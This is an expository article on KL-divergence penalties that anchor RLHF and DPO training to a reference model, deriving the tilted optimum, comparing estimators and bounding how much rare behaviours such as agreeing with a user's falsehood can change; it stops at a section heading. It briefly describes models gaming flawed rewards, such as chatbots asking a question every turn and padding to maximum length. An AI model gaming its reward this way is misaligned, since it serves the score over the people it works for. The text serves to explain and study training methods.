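# KL Anchoring to a Reference Model: What It Preserves, Including Flaws

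## How a KL penalty ties a model to its reference

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that is meant to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and is adjusted to raise that reward. The penalty reduces the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as the most popular restraint on such training, present in most implementations as of 2026. Developers adopted it mainly to stop models from producing degenerate text to raise a flawed reward. The formula doesn't distinguish the reference model's strengths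 from its flaws, so researchers disagree about whether the penalty preserves only knowledge and fluency or also bias, flattery and unsafe behaviour.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A developer first pretrains a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. The result is a base model, which continues text in any of the ways its training data did, including bad ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should learn about the misconception, but nobody wants it to state the misconception as fact in half of its answers on the subject.

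Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of good example answers. Afterward, the model responds to a question instead of, say, adding more questions to the list.

People then pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict those picks. In mathematics and programming, developers often skip this step and base the reward on whether an answer matches a known solution or passes a unit test.

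Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The training program samples answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model supplies the scores.

### KL divergence and its two directions

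For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence of P from Q is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over draws from P, of the log of P's probability divided by Q's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

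Suppose the reference answers a yes-or-no question with probability 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and after some training the policy gives each 0.5. Then KL(π || π_ref) is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, while KL(π_ref || π) is about 0.37 nats. Because these values differ, KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, although practitioners often call it one.

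The two directions can differ by far more than that. Suppose the policy always answers "yes". KL(π || π_ref) is then only log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, because it averages over the policy's own answers, and the reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. KL(π_ref || π) is infinite because the reference answers "no" one time in ten and the policy gives "no" zero probability.

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) calls KL(π_ref || π) the forward divergence and KL(π || π_ref) the reverse, where π is the distribution being trained. The KL penalty in RLHF is the reverse divergence. It heavily penalizes answers that the reference would almost never give, but only lightly penalizes dropping answers that the reference gives often. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (it tolerates a policy that settles on one cluster of likely answers)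 and forward KL "mode-covering". Amos notes that this contrast appears when the model family is not expressive enough to match its target, a condition that is often omitted.

The asymmetry shows up in trained models. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in a mathematics model after 100 further steps of reinforcement learning. A heavier penalty cut the reverse divergence drastically, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly. They think the policy had dropped some of the reference's ways of solving problems, which the penalty hardly discourages. But forward KL isn't always better. On mathematics with a small model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with reverse KL, probably because the forward version kept the model's answers more varied than was useful.

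### The objective and its optimum

The training objective is the expected reward minus the penalty, averaged over the training prompts:

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ) ].

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference, so moving one nat further is worthwhile only if it adds at least β of reward. When β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective without the penalty does not reward variety.

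When β is above zero, a short derivation gives an exact formula for the best policy. It treats each prompt separately and assumes the policy can take any probability distribution over responses to that prompt.

Write the divergence out as an average over the policy's answers. The quantity to maximise for prompt x is then

E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise:

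E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the fraction:

E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ].

This looks like a KL divergence already, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

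which is a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise becomes

KL( π(·|x) || π_opt(·|x) ) − log Z(x).

The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the unique optimum, where the objective equals β log Z(x).

π_opt, called the tilted distribution, is the reference's probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In this view, training updates prior beliefs about how to answer, and β controls how much the evidence counts.

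### Four answers to a false statement

Suppose a user asserts something false and the model has only four possible answers: a plain correction, a warm correction, agreement with the user, and gibberish. Agreement is the reference model's most likely answer. The reward is higher for either correction than for agreement, and very low for gibberish. β is 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimum |
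|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.2 | 1 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.309 |
| Warm correction | 0.3 | 1 | 7.389 | 2.217 | 0.463 |
| Agreement | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 1.087 | 0.227 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

The products sum to Z, about 4.78, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Both corrections become about one and a half times as likely as before, agreement falls from 40% to 23%, and gibberish nearly vanishes. The policy has moved about 0.21 nats from the reference in the reverse direction. (In the forward direction the figure is about 0.57, almost all of it due to the lost gibberish.)

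The optimal policy still agrees with a falsehood more than one time in five, and more training would not change that. Its expected reward is 0.885, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 × 0.21, which leaves about 0.78. A policy that always corrected the user, with the reference's own mix of plain and warm corrections, would earn the full reward of 1, but it would be 0.69 nats from the reference, so the penalty would reduce its net reward to 0.65. The reference itself incurs no penalty and nets 0.5.

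The outcome depends heavily on β. The optimal model agrees with the user about 0.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 39% of the time at β = 5, which is close to the reference model's rate. At β = 5, it also still produces gibberish in 6% of answers.

### Which model serves as the reference

The reference is usually the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard setup, in which the SFT model is both the frozen reference and the policy's starting point, so the KL penalty starts at zero. Other choices include the base model, an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run, and, in some variants that *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions, the current policy itself.

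β varies more than the choice of model does. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained with β = 0.001, and they describe such small penalties as normal in reasoning work. Experiments on the penalty itself often use values between 0.05 and 1. These values mean little without the scale of the reward r, because r and β affect the optimum only through their ratio, r/β.

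### The same anchor inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no reward model and no reinforcement learning loop, and its loss has no separate KL term. The anchor is there all the same. Rafailov and colleagues began from the formula for the optimum and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Any policy is the optimal policy for some reward, and one can recover that reward by comparing the policy with the reference. Z(x) would be impractical to compute for real text, but comparisons between answers don't require it. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards,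 and Z(x) cancels because it is the same in both.

That leaves a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The four-answer example confirms the algebra. For the plain correction, β times the log-ratio is 0.5 × log(0.309/0.2), or about 0.217. For agreement it is 0.5 × log(0.227/0.4), or about −0.283. The difference is 0.5, which equals the gap between their rewards and corresponds to people preferring the correction in 62% of comparisons. If the comparison data show the same 62%, the loss does not push the policy further. DPO therefore trains toward the same tilted distribution as RLHF, based on the same reference. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference on the preferred answers.

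### Estimating the penalty from samples

The sum in the definition of KL runs over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute for all but very short text, so training programs estimate it. They sample an answer from the policy, run both models over it, and add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the tokens. The simplest estimate, called K1, is the difference between the two totals, log(π/π_ref). In the four-answer example at its optimum, K1 is 0.43 when the sample is a correction and −0.57 when it is agreement. A single estimate can therefore be negative, but the average over many samples approaches the true KL of 0.21.

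A popular alternative, K3, is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π). It has the same average, is never negative, and is usually less noisy when the two models are close. But rare samples can dominate its average. In the example, the optimal policy gives the gibberish answer only about once in 2,600 samples, yet that answer accounts for nearly half of K3's average because the estimate jumps to about 255 when it appears. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that when the tails of the two distributions differ, K3 is not the strictly better estimator it is reputed to be.

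Noise in the estimate is a smaller problem than error in its gradient, the direction in which training shifts the parameters. An estimator can be right on average about the size of the divergence and wrong about its gradient, because KL(π || π_ref) depends on the policy in two ways: the policy appears inside the logarithm, and it also determines which answers enter the average. Software that puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it captures only the first dependence. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, puts the K3 estimator in the loss. Older RLHF programs instead subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, so the ordinary reinforcement learning update handles the second dependence.

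Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences. K1 in the loss has a gradient that averages zero, so it exerts no pull towards the reference at all and only adds noise. K3 in the loss has, on average, the gradient of the forward divergence. (They attach the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round; the usage here is Amos's.) It still pulls towards the reference, but the optimum is a different one:

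π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same expression for a forward-KL penalty. Applied to the four answers, it gives roughly 0.298, 0.447, 0.239 and 0.015. The first three barely differ from the tilted distribution, but gibberish survives about forty times as often. For real text even this is an idealisation, because programs apply the loss token by token and so ignore the effect of each token on the divergence later in the answer.

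Liu and colleagues compare how strongly the correct gradient and the gradient of K3 in the loss pull the policy toward the reference. For an answer that the policy has made 100 times as likely as the reference did, the correct gradient has a weight of log 100, about 4.6. K3 in the loss gives a weight of only 0.99, which can never exceed 1 however much more likely the answer becomes. For an answer that has become much rarer than in the reference, K3's weight grows without bound.

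The practical effect of this is less clear than the algebra. In the most systematic test, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with each estimator in each position.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
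| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable set-ups, K1 in the reward gave better models. With β at 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training did not cover. Llama gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, advises developers to put the penalty in the reward and cites a large advantage outside the training domain. The advice looks sound, but Qwen gained mostly outside the training domain and Llama mostly inside it, so it is hard to say that a correct gradient helps generalisation in particular.

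Experiments disagree on whether K3 in the loss performs differently from a correct gradient, and the reason is unclear. Tang and Munos found that the two gave almost the same trade-off between reward and divergence when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. They suspected that the two directions of KL are nearly the same while the policy stays close to the reference. They saw a clear difference only when they used the divergence to train a small model to imitate a much larger one, where the two models were far apart. Shah and colleagues saw a gap even though they used far larger values of β, which should keep the policy even closer to the reference. They measured performance on held-out tests rather than by training reward, which may partly explain the different result. They also tracked forward KL and the variety of the model's answers during training, and concluded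 that neither explained the gap.

Even a correct penalty could reduce performance in these experiments. Within the stable set-ups, a larger β lowered test scores, and when Shah and colleagues trained another model to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the run with no penalty did best. The penalty helped when the answers came from out-of-date copies of the policy, as they do in many large training runs. In that case, training was unstable without the penalty, and either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it.

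One fix is to use K2, which is half the square of the log-ratio. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct when it is used in the loss and the answers come from the current policy. Liu and colleagues found that it kept a small mathematics model closer to its reference than K3 did at the same β. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) offers another estimator, which computes the terms for a chosen set of tokens exactly and samples the rest, so that both its value and its gradient are correct on average. In comparisons of published results, the choice of estimator and where it is placed matter as much as β. Two experiments that both report β = 0.05 may have held their models to the reference with different strength, and if one of them used K1 in the loss, it had no working anchor.

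## What the mathematics guarantees, and where it stops

A correctly implemented KL penalty steers training toward the tilted distribution. Several facts about this distribution follow from a line or two of algebra, and people who disagree about the penalty all accept them. These facts also predate language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same exponential form in statistical physics and in control theory from the 2000s, and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it. People can still dispute how much we can infer from them about a trained network, which may be some way from the tilted distribution.

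### Odds between two answers

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z. For a fixed prompt,

π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

Training therefore changes the odds between two answers only through the difference in their rewards. In the four-answer example, the reference model gives the warm correction 1.5 times as often as the plain one. Both have the same reward, so the ratio is still 1.5 at the optimum (0.463 to 0.309). Agreement starts out twice as likely as the plain correction, but its reward is 0.5 lower, so at β = 0.5 that ratio falls by a factor of e, from 2 to 0.74.

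When two answers earn the same reward, β drops out of the formula. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress that lowering β therefore does not help a good answer that the reference rarely gives catch up with an equally good one that it gives often. A developer who lowers β to free a model from the reference's habits will not succeed where the reward scores the habit and its alternative equally. The same is true of software that in effect applies a forward-KL penalty, because equal rewards also cancel in that penalty's optimum.

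A small β magnifies differences in reward. At β = 0.001, if one answer scores 0.01 higher than another, its relative odds are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can lose nearly all its variety even when the algorithm optimises the objective correctly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) starts from the same formula and reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that a KL penalty prevents such collapse, because every answer the reference can give keeps a non-zero probability. Both derivations are right, but GX-Chen and colleagues describe the practical result better, because in the four-answer example at β = 0.001, agreement has a probability of less than 10⁻²¹⁷ and no user will ever see it.

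The odds formula also gives the extra reward needed to change the reference's proportions. To make the plain correction as common as the warm one, a developer would have to add β log 1.5 to the plain correction's reward, or about 0.2 at β = 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues used this idea in a training method that adds reward to good answers the reference seldom gives. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the answers became more varied without getting worse.

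### Answers the reference never gives

If π_ref(y) is zero, then π_opt(y) is also zero, however high the reward, because the formula multiplies by π_ref(y). Equivalently, a policy that gave such an answer would incur an infinite penalty. This guarantee holds for the reverse divergence but not the forward divergence, which doesn't specifically penalize answers that the reference never gives.

Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing in a language model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. Every finite text therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the generation rules block particular tokens. The practical question is whether an answer is common enough to turn up in the samples drawn from the policy during training.

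Sampling can't show exactly how rare an unseen behaviour is. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a behaviour never appears in 8,192 independent samples, its true probability could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. A developer might reasonably describe the behaviour as absent from the reference model after that many samples. Whether training could then make it common depends on the range of the reward and on β.

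### The largest change a reward can produce

Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's answers, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/β). If the highest possible reward exceeds the lowest by R, the factor exp(r/β)/Z therefore lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). The same limits apply to the factor for a behaviour, such as flattering the user, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that show it. They also apply to the factor by which the behaviour's odds change, which is a slightly stronger result and keeps the upper bound on its probability below 100%.

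With rewards between 0 and 1, the limits are as follows.

| β | exp(R/β) | Highest share for a one-in-a-million behaviour | Lowest share for a 90% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0007% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.000002% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | practically 100% | practically 0 |

Halving β squares the factor, so the guarantee goes from strict to meaningless over a fairly narrow range. At β = 1 the anchor strongly constrains the model, and a habit present in 90% of the reference's answers can't fall below 77%, whatever the reward. At β = 0.1 the 22,000-fold limit constrains only very rare behaviours. The behaviour that never appeared in 8,192 samples could still reach 89% of the optimum's answers if its true rate was 1 in 2,700. At β = 0.001, the value used for DeepSeek-R1, there is effectively no limit.

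All this assumes that R is finite. That assumption can fail when a reward model has heavy-tailed errors and occasionally gives a bad answer an enormous score, or when reward accumulates over a long task. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a minimal example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference picks each half the time, and the episode may end at any step. At β = 1, the optimal policy picks the rewarded action 73% of the time, only 1.46 times as often as the reference. Over 50 choices in a row, though, these factors multiply to about 180 million. Because an episode can run to any length, the ratio for whole episodes has no upper limit, even though each step stays close to the reference.

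### What a KL budget permits

The reward gain puts a separate limit on how far the optimum can move. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give the short proof. The optimum must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, which pays no penalty. Its gain in expected reward therefore has to cover the penalty, and rearranging gives

KL(π_opt || π_ref) ≤ (gain in expected reward) / β.

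Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives an identity that shows exactly how loose this bound is: the gain divided by β equals the reverse divergence plus the forward divergence. In the four-answer example, the gain of 0.385 divided by 0.5 gives 0.77 nats, the sum of 0.205 (reverse) and 0.565 (forward). A pass-or-fail reward adds a second ceiling. Wu and colleagues show that the policy that succeeds every time with the least divergence from the reference keeps the reference's successful answers in their existing proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence is −log c, where c is the reference's success rate. If c is 10%, the optimum never moves more than 2.3 nats, even at β = 0.001, where the bound from the reward gain would allow 900.

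To see what a given number of nats means for one behaviour, sort all possible answers into two piles, those that show the behaviour and those that don't. The data-processing inequality states that sorting can't increase a divergence. So if the reference shows the behaviour with probability p and the policy with probability q,

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ KL(π || π_ref).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this for correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses it for business recommendations. The inequality holds for any policy, including a half-trained one. Wu and colleagues also show that a policy can reach the limit exactly by scaling the probabilities of the two groups up or down while keeping the proportions within each group the same.

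A small total KL divergence from the reference is compatible with a dramatic change in a rare behaviour. If all of the divergence goes into one behaviour that the reference shows once in a million answers, a limit of one nat allows that behaviour to rise to about 9.5% of answers, and ten nats allow about 76%. Best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, can raise such a behaviour much less. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the divergence that such sampling produces. By that bound, one nat corresponds to picking the best of about six answers, and ten nats to the best of about 60,000. Picking from six can raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to six in a million at most.

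The same arithmetic applies to skills. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a trained model that solves it 90% of the time must have a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats from the reference on that problem.

The two limits apply together, and either can be the tighter one. At β = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum can in principle diverge from the reference model by up to ten nats. That limit alone would let the one-in-a-million behaviour reach 76%, but the limit on odds holds it to 2.2%. Knowing only a trained model's divergence is therefore less informative than knowing β and the range of the reward, provided that training reached the optimum.

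### The cost of removing a flaw

If a behaviour had probability p, removing it completely and rescaling the reference's other answers makes each of them 1/(1 − p) times as likely, and the KL divergence from the reference is −ln(1 − p). That is 0.105 nats for a behaviour in 10% of answers, 2.3 for one in 90% and 4.6 for one in 99%. Partial removal produces a smaller divergence, which is close to zero for small corrections. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for small shifts the divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities, so it grows with the square of the shift. Cutting a flaw from 10% to 9% of answers produces a divergence of about 0.0006 nats.

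Park calculated how many nats of divergence it takes to bring a dominant recommendation down to half of answers: 0.51 from 90%, 1.61 from 99% and 2.76 from 99.9%. He concludes that a strong default becomes effectively irreversible when the budget is small. His budget describes how far a customer can push a finished commercial model by prompting, and the conclusion may well hold there. In reinforcement learning, the objective subtracts β of reward for each nat of divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.28 for moving 2.76 nats and 0.46 for erasing a behaviour present in 99% of answers. At β = 0.001, the penalty for erasing that behaviour is less than 0.005.

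The optimum never pays for complete removal, because the formula leaves every answer some probability. How far it goes depends on the reward. If all answers with the flaw earn one reward and all answers without it earn another, the odds formula applies to the two groups as wholes. Going from 90% to 1% means going from odds of 9 to odds of 1/99, a factor of 891. Since log 891 is 6.8, the reward gap has to be 6.8β:

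- At β = 0.5, the gap must be 3.4.
- At β = 0.1, it must be 0.68.
- At β = 0.001, it must be 0.0068.

For a reward between 0 and 1, the first of these is impossible. The second would require the flaw to be one of the main things that lower an answer's reward. A reward model could produce the third difference by accident.

At the small values of β normal in reasoning work, an ideally trained model keeps a flaw because the reward does not separate flawed answers from flawless ones, or separates them by only a few multiples of β. The penalty for leaving the reference can't explain why the flaw survives at these values. If both kinds of answer receive exactly the same reward, training never changes their ratio. If the flaw tends to accompany something the reward favours, training makes it more common (for small changes, by its covariance with the reward divided by β). At large values of β, the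 penalty is a real obstacle to removing the flaw, as the 77% in the table shows.

Useful behaviors can be removed with as little KL divergence as flaws. If the reference checks its result by a second method in 10% of its answers, training can remove that habit with a divergence of only 0.105 nats. The mathematics model that Huang and colleagues trained may have lost some of its ways of solving problems for this reason.

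### Rare prompts and new prompts

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the training objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so the ideal optimum satisfies every limit above on every prompt in training. The divergence that a training program reports, however, is an average over prompts, and theoretical work often assumes closeness only on average, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) does.

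The average divergence can be small even if the policy has changed a lot on rare prompts. Suppose the average is 0.1 nats and questions about medication make up one prompt in 1,000. If the policy didn't change on any other prompts, its divergence on those questions could average 100 nats. At the ideal optimum, the divergence on any prompt is at most R/β, where R is the reward range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is ten nats, which is still large enough to allow an unwelcome change. To rule one out, a developer has to measure the divergence on those prompts specifically.

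The objective contains no reward or penalty for prompts outside the training set, so a model could behave in any way on them and still score perfectly. Because a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, keeping it close to the reference on the training prompts probably keeps it fairly close on similar ones, but no theorem guarantees this.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal optimum is at least as likely as the reference to solve any training problem. They then compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a reasoning model, with the model it started from, giving each the same large number of attempts at every test question. ProRL solved 48 questions that the earlier model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the earlier model did solve, which is the opposite of what the proof alone would lead a reader to expect. This doesn't contradict the proof, which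 assumes a fixed reference and covers only the prompts in training, because ProRL's developers reset the reference periodically and the test questions were new. ProRL may also be able to solve some of the 175, but so rarely that it failed every attempt by chance.

### Networks short of the optimum

Even on the training prompts, a network only approaches the tilted distribution. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) and *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use the fact that a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from that distribution. Suppose a run ends within 0.01 of the best possible value. At β = 0.1, the policy is within 0.1 nats of the tilted distribution, so a behaviour that appears in one in a million answers under that distribution could appear in about 1.2%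 of the policy's answers. At β = 0.001, the policy could be ten nats away, and the behaviour could appear in 76% of its answers. When β is very small, a nearly perfect training score is therefore almost no evidence about which of the reference's behaviours the model has inherited.

Some of the distance comes from the path that training takes. In the four-answer example, suppose a program starts from the reference and adjusts each answer's raw score by the plain policy gradient. Each score changes in proportion to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Both corrections beat the average by 0.5, but the warm one has probability 0.3 and the plain one 0.2, so the warm one gains faster and the ratio between them climbs above 1.5. The penalty pulls the ratio back only after it has drifted, with a force proportional to β. If β is tiny or training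 stops early, the drift remains, and the more common of two equally good answers ends up with a larger share than the formula gives it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes policies settling on a few of many comparably good outcomes more to the pursuit of expected reward than to poor exploration or weak regularisation.

A network may also be unable to represent the ideal, tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the one before. The experiment optimised a pass-or-fail reward with a weak penalty, starting from eight random models. The share of valid outputs approached 100%, but variety fell toward zero and the models ended up far from the tilted distribution. Other bigram models were much closer to it but produced more invalid outputs.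 The closest by forward divergence produced valid text only 43% of the time. Because the tilted distribution contains almost no invalid text, reverse KL heavily penalises any model that produces some, so the best available compromise was a narrow set of safe outputs. Large language models are far more flexible than bigram models, so the effect should be weaker in them, though how much weaker is unclear.

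*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) provides some evidence from a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters, comparing six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the ideal case, the mix among equally rewarded correct solutions would be the same at all six values. In the experiment, the balance between variety and correctness depended strongly on β and on the task. On PantryPlan, β = 0.3 kept the variety score at 0.93, close to the initial model's 0.91, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the model solved only 21% at the same β, compared with 82% for a method that trains on stored correct solutions instead of using a penalty. If the reward ran from 0 to 1, the theory predicts a low figure like this for problems that the reference rarely solves, because at β = 0.3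 the odds of solving them can rise at most 28-fold.

Yamamoto and Kawahara use their bound to argue that a round of preference training changes how a model retrieves its knowledge but roughly preserves what it has stored. They add that the bound covers only the ideal optimum, which a network trained for too long can overshoot, and they saw accuracy drop late in their own runs. Their argument also relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any behaviour's probability to the square root of half the KL divergence. When the divergence exceeds two nats, this limit is above 1 and no longer constrains the change.

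The penalty's effect on the reasoning before an answer is less clear. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a reward for agreeing with the majority of a model's own answers. It argues that a penalty summed over tokens encourages the model to change only the few tokens of the final answer, since changing the reasoning too would add to the penalty at many more positions. The exact optimum, however, changes the reasoning too. Suppose half of the reference's reasoning leads to A and half to B, and the stated answer follows the reasoning 99% of the time. Making the model always answer A by altering only the last tokens adds about 2.3 nats of divergence, because half the time the model has to contradict its own reasoning. Removing the responses that end in B adds only 0.69 nats, and it also removes most of the reasoning that leads to B. Still, training software often ignores how a token affects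 the divergence later in the response, so a real run could end up changing only the final tokens.

The exponential formula needs a further correction for agents that use tools. If a tool's output is partly random, applying the formula to whole episodes would make high-reward outputs more likely even after the same tool call, which no policy can do. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* explains that the true optimum changes only the agent's choices, not the environment's probabilities. The odds formula then applies to each action, with a measure of expected future reward and penalties replacing the reward for a finished answer. As a result, two episodes that earn the same reward do not necessarily keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference.

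## The case that the reference is worth keeping

The mathematics applies to any reference, good or bad. Supporters of the KL penalty also argue that the references developers actually use, which have learned from a large body of human work, contain knowledge that no reward covers, and that reinforcement learning can destroy this knowledge while the score keeps rising. Experiments from 2016 to 2020 provided the first evidence for this claim. Korbak and colleagues later made a theoretical argument for the penalty that treats training as updating a set of beliefs.

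### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied the penalty to models that compose melodies and design molecules. The melody model first learned to predict the next note in tunes from 30,000 songs, but 63% of the notes it produced were in excessively repeated runs. The researchers then trained it with a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key, while penalising divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, and the excessive repetition almost vanished.

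A hand-written reward is incomplete, and they did not claim that their rules captured good music. Data can also contain biases, and they suggested the method as a way to reduce bias in trained models. The penalty's early supporters therefore accepted that the reference could have faults. They expected the reward to correct the faults that someone had identified, and the reference to supply everything else.

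A model trained on the music rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The original model gave this model's notes a typical probability of about 1 in 38. There were 38 options at each step, so by that measure its choices were no better than random. The penalised models did better on this measure, and in a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred their melodies to the original model's. But the test didn't include the model trained on rules alone, so it can't show whether listeners would have noticed the loss.

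The molecule experiment is weaker evidence for keeping the reference. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model drifted toward simple molecules with many carbon atoms, even though Jaques and colleagues had added a special penalty for implausibly long carbon chains. They point out that carbon was already very common under the reference. A KL penalty does little to prevent a shortcut that the reference makes likely.

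In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on logged conversations. They rewarded the chatbots for asking questions and for signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as laughter and long chats. Without the KL penalty, a chatbot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum 30 tokens, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible English and became more polite and cheerful. Users gave them totals of 14.0 to 14.7 across five seven-point scales, compared with 11.9 for the standard unpenalised version. Their quality ratings were no better than those of the model before reinforcement learning, so the penalty had preserved quality but the reward had added little that users noticed.

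### Human judgments as the reward

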